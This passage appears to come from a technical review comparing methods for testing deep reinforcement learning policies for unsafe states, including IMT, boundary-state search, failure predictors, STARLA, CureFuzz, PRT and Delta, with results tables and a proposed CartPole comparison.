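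In Barcelona, the budget limited how many failures RT could find. RT had 2,000 queries and allowed 100 steps per run. A run that fails because the agent doesn't arrive in time uses all 100 steps, so RT could have found at most 20 such failures. It found 13.25 on average, and those runs alone used about two thirds of the budget.

The best measure would be how many avoidable unsafe states each method finds with a given number of queries. Pranger and colleagues had unusually complete data for this comparison. The first optimistic estimate shows which states are solvable, and the final verdicts show in which of these the policy fails.

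### Untried comparisons

Only five of the ten policies in the experiments came from deep reinforcement learning: two for the robot, two for Barcelona and one for *Skiing*. Each environment also needed a model that someone had to build. The floor and the street map are small grid worlds whose rules the researchers wrote, and the drone's model divides continuous space into a finite number of regions. None of the tests measured how accurate the verdicts are when the model is wrong.

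Both baselines choose states at random, and Pranger and colleagues did not compare IMT with search-based tools or *fuzzers*, which generate many test cases and look for failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing under the same conditions in three environments, but did not include IMT. Random testing found more crashes than many of the fuzzers on simple tasks, while guidance mattered more on complex ones. Random testing can therefore be a strong baseline on a simple task, but beating it there is little evidence of how a method would do on a complex one.

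*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) reports that its method reduces testing effort by over 50 per cent compared with random testing, and a main measure is the effort needed to find the first failure. By that measure, the ranking would help little with the first robot policy, because 51 of the 196 states fail and a tester who examined states at random would find one after about four tries. IMT has the more ambitious goal of a verdict for every state, so its larger savings can't be compared directly with those of methods that stop at the first failure.

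IMT would also be hard to add to Kang and colleagues' comparison. Their driving simulator describes each test case with 66 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just two intervals would give 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, starting situations, far too many for a model checker. It would be easier to run the fuzzers on the robot and the drone, where IMT has already identified the failing states.

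### Replications and extensions

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiments or an extension of IMT as a testing method. Pranger and colleagues presented the work in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, and released their code and policies so that others could repeat it. Later papers, including one by Betten and colleagues, have cited IMT without running it again. The closest follow-up is by Rieder and colleagues, who work on explaining shields and don't use their analysis to test policies.

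Other testing methods have had more scrutiny than IMT. Kang and colleagues describe a study that replicated one fuzzer, MDPFuzz, and extended its evaluation to new tasks. They used the updated version in their comparison because differences between versions can affect the results. Such differences could also affect IMT's results, since most of its measured time went into parts of the program that the paper doesn't describe.

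Pranger and colleagues planned to extend IMT to random policies and learned models, and to simplify the models of large environments. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* provides some groundwork for learned models. It groups the states observed while an agent acts, estimates the transitions between the groups, and proposes the resulting models as a basis for testing deep RL agents. But a model learned from one agent's runs has little data on actions that the agent rarely takes, and IMT needs the outcomes of those actions to calculate how much a decision matters.

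## How do other testing methods choose where to test?

IMT looks for states where a mistake would matter. These are often different from the states where the policy is likely to fail, which many other methods look for. Suppose the car approaching a wall has a policy that brakes at 50 metres. A search for failures leads to the state at 30 metres, where the car crashes whatever the policy does, while a search for important decisions leads to the state at 50 metres, where this policy makes the right choice. Searching for failures can find one sooner, but the policy may not have caused it. IMT avoids states where failure is inevitable, but it uses tests on decisions that the policy gets right.

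The methods below don't need a full model, so they can test agents in games and simulators that are far too large for a model checker.

### Where a search has to turn back

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano and colleagues look for important decisions without a model. Two of them, Tappler and Könighofer, later worked on IMT. A state is *bad* if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from there. A *boundary state* is not bad, but some action there can lead to a bad state. The car is in a bad state at 30 metres and in a boundary state at 50.

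To find boundary states, a program solves the task by *depth-first search*. This is like exploring a maze by following one path until it ends and then going back to the last junction:

1. Start in the initial state and try an action.
2. If the action leads to a new state, continue from there.
3. On reaching an unsafe state, or after trying every action in a state without success, go back one state and try the next action.
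4. Stop at the goal. The states that the program never had to abandon form a run that solves the task.
5. Mark each state on this run where the program tried a different action first and had to turn back. These are the boundary states.

Tappler and colleagues' example has two actions, a and b, and the program numbers the states in the order it finds them. From s0, action a leads to s1. There the program tries a again, enters s2, and eventually gives up on s2, s3, s4 and s5. Back in s1, it tries b, which leads to s6, and from s6 action a leads to s7. There it tries a, gives up on s8 and s9, and then tries b, which leads to the goal, s10. The solving run is therefore s0, s1, s6, s7, s10, and the boundary states are s1 and s7.

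A test replays the actions of the solving run up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. Testers can also hand over control a few steps before or after the boundary state, or stop the replay k steps before it and try every sequence of k actions before handing over. With two available actions and k = 3, this takes eight tests per boundary state.

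If outcomes depend on chance, the program has to repeat each action to see where it can lead. For a smallest transition probability p and a confidence level c, Tappler and colleagues use

$$\text{repetitions} = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 repetitions, which is enough to see one particular outcome with 90 per cent confidence. But if an action had ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions would reveal all ten only about 30 per cent of the time.

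Boundary states can also differ from the states that IMT ranks highest when actions have random outcomes. If every action has one certain outcome, the boundary states are exactly those with an initial rank of 1. With random outcomes, a state whose worst action leads to lava only once in a thousand attempts is still a boundary state, though its rank is only about 0.001. A state with a rank of 0.9 may not be one, because its worst action leads to a state where the agent still has a slim chance of avoiding the lava.

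### Does the search find dangerous states?

Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play *Super Mario Bros.* They ran each test ten times, for 40 steps after the handover. The agent with the most controls failed in about 38 per cent of the runs from boundary states, compared with 10 per cent for the agent that could only run and jump to the right. Tests just before and after the boundary states also exposed some violations that the tests at those states had missed.

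The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster. But Tappler and colleagues compared agents with each other and did not compare boundary states with random ones. The failure rates therefore show that the agents were unsafe, but they don't measure how much the search helped to reveal this.

A drawback is that the program has to solve the task before testing can start. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a wrong jump usually kills the player soon, so the search only has to go back a few steps. If a mistake became fatal 50 steps later, a search with two actions might have to try up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sequences before it went back far enough. Merging similar states reduces this number, and Tappler and colleagues also limited the search to two actions. They plan to apply the method to other tasks where a search or some specialised technique can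 find a solution. A person's successful run could also provide a solution, but it wouldn't show where a search would have had to turn back.

The algorithm can also mark harmless states as boundary states. It never explores a state twice, so in a maze where a state is just a position, it would enter a dead end, find nothing new and backtrack. It would then mark the entrance as a boundary state, although nothing in the dead end is dangerous. This was hardly an issue in the *Super Mario Bros.* experiments, because the search could only move right. In any environment, the search marks boundary states only along a single run, so it may miss many others.

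### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to predict where an agent will fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples of failure. One agent in the paper failed about once in 110,000 runs, after 300,000 training runs. The network therefore learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often and whose failures were already in the training records.

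The predictor estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition, the stage of training and, for some agents, how randomly the agent was acting at the time. To test the final agent, the program draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of failure and runs the agent from there. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

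The predictions don't have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose the true probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends on the starting condition x and h on the version θ of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor learns g 100 times as fast because it has more failures to learn from. It may badly misjudge h for the final agent, but that multiplies all its predictions by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

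Uesato and colleagues tried this on two tasks, with five agents each. In the driving task, a run starts on a randomly generated track, and the agent fails if the car hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a simulated body starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. The table gives medians.

| Task | Runs to first failure, random starts | Runs to first failure, predictor | Reduction | Time, random starts | Time, predictor (with its training) |
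|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The time savings are smaller, 27-fold and 61-fold, mostly because the predictor has to be trained. When each run needs a physical robot or a human supervisor, the number of runs matters more.

Random testing is also a weak baseline here. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, most recent first, took a median of 10,000 runs to find a humanoid failure. Random testing took 11 times as many runs, and the predictor took about 300 times fewer. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred, so the tester had to return to random starts.

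### From finding a failure to estimating the risk

The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues draw ordinary starting conditions and accept each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted probability of failure. A start with f = 0.25 has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, and one with f = 0.01 has a 10 per cent chance. To correct for this uneven selection, they weight each failure by the inverse of its acceptance probability, as in other importance sampling. A failure from the first start counts as 1/0.5 = 2 and one from the second as 1/0.1 = 10, before a final rescaling. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as f is never zero where the agent can fail.

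This method needed 750 driving runs to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The improvement is much smaller than for finding a first failure, because a good estimate has to cover every common kind of failure.

The approach relies on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work for entirely new kinds of failure. If the predictor gives a very low value to a start that leads to a new kind of failure, the tester will rarely try that start and will often underestimate the risk. The predictor also gives high values to starts from which no agent could succeed, because every version of the agent fails there.

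### Genetic search

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that uses a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by combining and altering the best ones. The candidates are recorded runs. STARLA begins with runs from random starting conditions and creates new ones by joining the beginning of one run to the end of another that passes through a similar state, or by changing a single step.

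STARLA prioritizes runs with a low total reward, a high predicted probability of failure or low certainty. Certainty is the average difference in probability between the chosen action and the next most likely one. When it is low, a small change can easily make the agent act differently. STARLA predicts failures with a random forest, a standard machine learning method, trained partly on runs recorded during the agent's training. Later runs get more weight because they come from policies closer to the final one.

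STARLA decides which states are similar by dividing the action values into intervals. With intervals 0.1 wide, two states count as the same if their values for each action fall into the same interval, as 0.42 and 0.48 would for moving forward. This grouping makes learning easier, but it depends on the agent's own action values. If the robot's network hasn't learned that the lava is dangerous, STARLA may group a tile beside it with a harmless one.

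For agents playing *CartPole* and *MountainCar*, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of runs. When a run is made by joining parts of other runs, the tester has to check that the agent would really choose those actions, because otherwise the run isn't evidence against the policy.

### Curiosity-driven fuzzing

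The fuzzer CureFuzz makes small changes to promising starting conditions and runs the agent from the new ones. To decide what is promising, it partly relies on how unfamiliar the resulting states are. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, explain how it measures this with two neural networks. One network, T, has random weights that never change. The other, P, learns to imitate T's output on every state that the fuzzer has seen. The novelty of a state s is the remaining error:

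$$\text{novelty}(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

T's output is meaningless, but T gives similar outputs for similar states. P is therefore also accurate on unseen states that resemble familiar ones, and its error is large only in unexplored areas. If T assigned an unrelated random number to each state, P could only memorise the numbers, and every new state would look equally novel.

He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for two hours at a time on agents that succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of ordinary runs. It found an average of 77 failures in CartPole and 1,184 in Acrobot. However, novelty does not directly measure importance or failure, because even a harmless state, such as the corner of an empty floor, is novel until the fuzzer has visited it.

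### Starting with the hardest versions of a task

PRT, a method by Lin and colleagues, chooses tests based on the task, without using the policy or its rewards. For each number that describes a starting condition, the tester specifies which values make the task hardest. In CartPole, these are the extremes, where the cart starts far from the centre or the pole is already tilting and moving. In MountainCar, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley with no speed.

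PRT also spreads its tests out, in case failures occur elsewhere. Suppose a starting condition is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The upper end of the range, 1, is 0.3 away from the nearest test, while 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, is 0.2 away. PRT therefore tries a value near 1 next and then one near 0.5. When a starting condition has several numbers, PRT handles them one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest gap. This method favours the edges of the range, so for tasks such as MountainCar, PRT transforms the range so that the edges correspond to the middle.

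Lin and colleagues applied it to agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer guided partly by rewards.

| Method | CartPole | LunarLander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
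| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

PRT needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing, a reduction the paper's abstract gives as "over 50%". PRT's advantage over CureFuzz on the humanoid task was not statistically significant.

The two fuzzers did much worse than random testing in CartPole, where every successful run earns the same reward of 500, even if it nearly failed. In MountainCar, runs close to failure earn low rewards, which guide a fuzzer towards failures, so MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. But both fuzzers also received 2,000 successful tests to prepare with, which the 96 can't include. Adding them would bring MDPFuzz's total far above PRT's.

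PRT depends on the tester correctly judging which situations are hard. In MountainCar, it lost part of its advantage because the tests were concentrated at the bottom of the valley, while the failures were some distance away. PRT is also little help in finding mistakes in easy situations, where it relies only on the even spread of its tests.

### Looking for poor decisions instead of crashes

An agent can avoid every crash and still perform badly, but a tester usually doesn't know the best achievable reward. Delta, a method by He and colleagues, therefore compares the agent with a second one, the *challenger*. It first runs CureFuzz on the agent for two hours and saves every run. It then trains the challenger on these recordings, without using the simulator during training. Finally, it runs both agents from the same starting conditions and reports a problem whenever the challenger earns more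 reward.

IMT's estimate is optimistic, whereas the challenger's reward is a lower bound on the best achievable reward, and only if nothing in the environment depends on chance. A challenger can expose problems without being better than the agent overall. In Acrobot, the challengers scored slightly lower on average than the agent but exposed an average of 5,450 problems.

Delta spends more tests near starting conditions where the challenger has a large lead, the states are unfamiliar or the two agents take different paths. Across five environments, it found an average of 2,518 problems per two-hour run. Its count was on average 50.2 per cent higher than that of the best of three other tools in each environment. All the tools used the same challenger to judge the results, but only Delta used it to choose tests. The others were designed to find crashes, so it isn't surprising that Delta found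 more problems.

The counts also include many trivial or similar cases. Any lead by the challenger is recorded as a bug in the agent, even if the challenger reaches the top of the hill only one step sooner. The 3,752 problems in MountainCar fell into only 58 cells of the grid that He and colleagues used to count distinct problems.

### Does retraining fix the problems?

He and colleagues also used the results to improve the agents, retraining them on the runs in which the challenger had done better rather than on the failures. Then they repeated the tests that the original agents had failed and ran CureFuzz on the retrained agents for another two hours.

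| Environment | Failures of the original agent | Of these, left after retraining | Failures in the new CureFuzz test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 |

Retraining helped, but repeating the old tests made it look better than it was. The retrained Walker2D agent passed almost all the old tests, which suggested 98 per cent fewer failures, but a new search found 105 failures, a reduction of only 58 per cent. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the new search found only 31 per cent fewer failures than before. A tester who retrains a policy should therefore search again from scratch. He and colleagues compared the retrained agents only with the originals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of runs and how much from additional training of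 any kind.

### Tests that many policies fail

Most of these methods choose tests for one policy, and retraining can make the tests obsolete. Betten and colleagues instead select tests that are hard for policies in general, so that developers can reuse them. They run m trained policies on each candidate test x and score it by

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

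A hopeless test therefore gets the lowest score instead of the highest. To keep the tests varied, Betten and colleagues group them by how differently the policies behave and how confident the policies are, and keep only the hardest test in each group.

They took failures that MDPFuzz had found for a single policy in four simplified Atari games, used 15 policies to select the hardest, and tried the tests on 20 other policies. In Breakout, about 24 per cent of these 20 policies failed an average test chosen for the single policy. Selecting tests by difficulty raised this by about 17 percentage points. In the other games, the increase was 5 to 10 points. Using more policies for selection makes the tests harder, but with diminishing returns, while the computation required grows in proportion to the number of policies.

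Some of the failures in the experiment may not be due to flaws in the policy. In Space Invaders, only about 38 per cent of the tests chosen for the single policy could be passed by another policy, compared with 89 per cent in Seaquest. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining tests are impossible, though some may be too hard for the policies they had.

A reusable test suite is good at finding common weaknesses but can miss unusual ones. A test that only one of 15 policies fails scores 1/15, and a harder test of the same kind will replace it.

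### How the methods compare with IMT

| Method | Access needed | What guides the choice | What a clean result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMT | model, and the policy's action in chosen states | gap between best and worst action | passed states meet the threshold, if the model is correct |
| Boundary-state search | simulator that can return to earlier states | places where the search had to turn back | no violation in runs near one solving run |
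| Failure predictor | training records, choice of starting conditions | failures of earlier versions | no failure in the runs, or an estimated failure rate |
| STARLA | simulator, training records, action values | low reward, predicted failure, low certainty | the search found no failing run within its budget |
| CureFuzz | simulator, states and rewards | includes how unfamiliar the states are | no failure in the starts it tried |
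| PRT | choice of starting conditions, knowledge of the task | difficulty of the task, even spread | no failure in the hard and evenly spread starts it tried |
| Delta | simulator, recorded states, actions and rewards | includes the challenger's lead | the challenger did no better from the starts tried |
| Reusable test suites | simulator, several trained policies | share of policies that fail | the policy handles situations that defeat many others |

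Only IMT can prove that a policy is safe in states that nobody tested. Finding no failures with the other methods doesn't even give the usual statistical bound on the failure rate, because these methods deliberately sample starting states differently from how they occur in normal use. The exception is Uesato and colleagues' risk estimate, which corrects for this difference.

None of these studies ran IMT, and four of the methods predate it. Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing and four recent tools, but not with STARLA, boundary-state search or Uesato and colleagues' predictor. Zolfagharian and colleagues report an advantage only over random testing. It is therefore unknown whether a tester with a fixed number of runs would find more avoidable failures by looking for important decisions or for likely failures.

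CartPole would be a good place to compare the methods, since STARLA, PRT and Delta have all used it. Its state consists of four numbers, so dividing each number's range into 20 intervals gives 160,000 states, few enough for a model checker. IMT could then find the solvable states in which the policy fails, and the tester could count how many of these each method finds. The intervals would make the model slightly inaccurate, so the tester would have to confirm each failure in the simulator.
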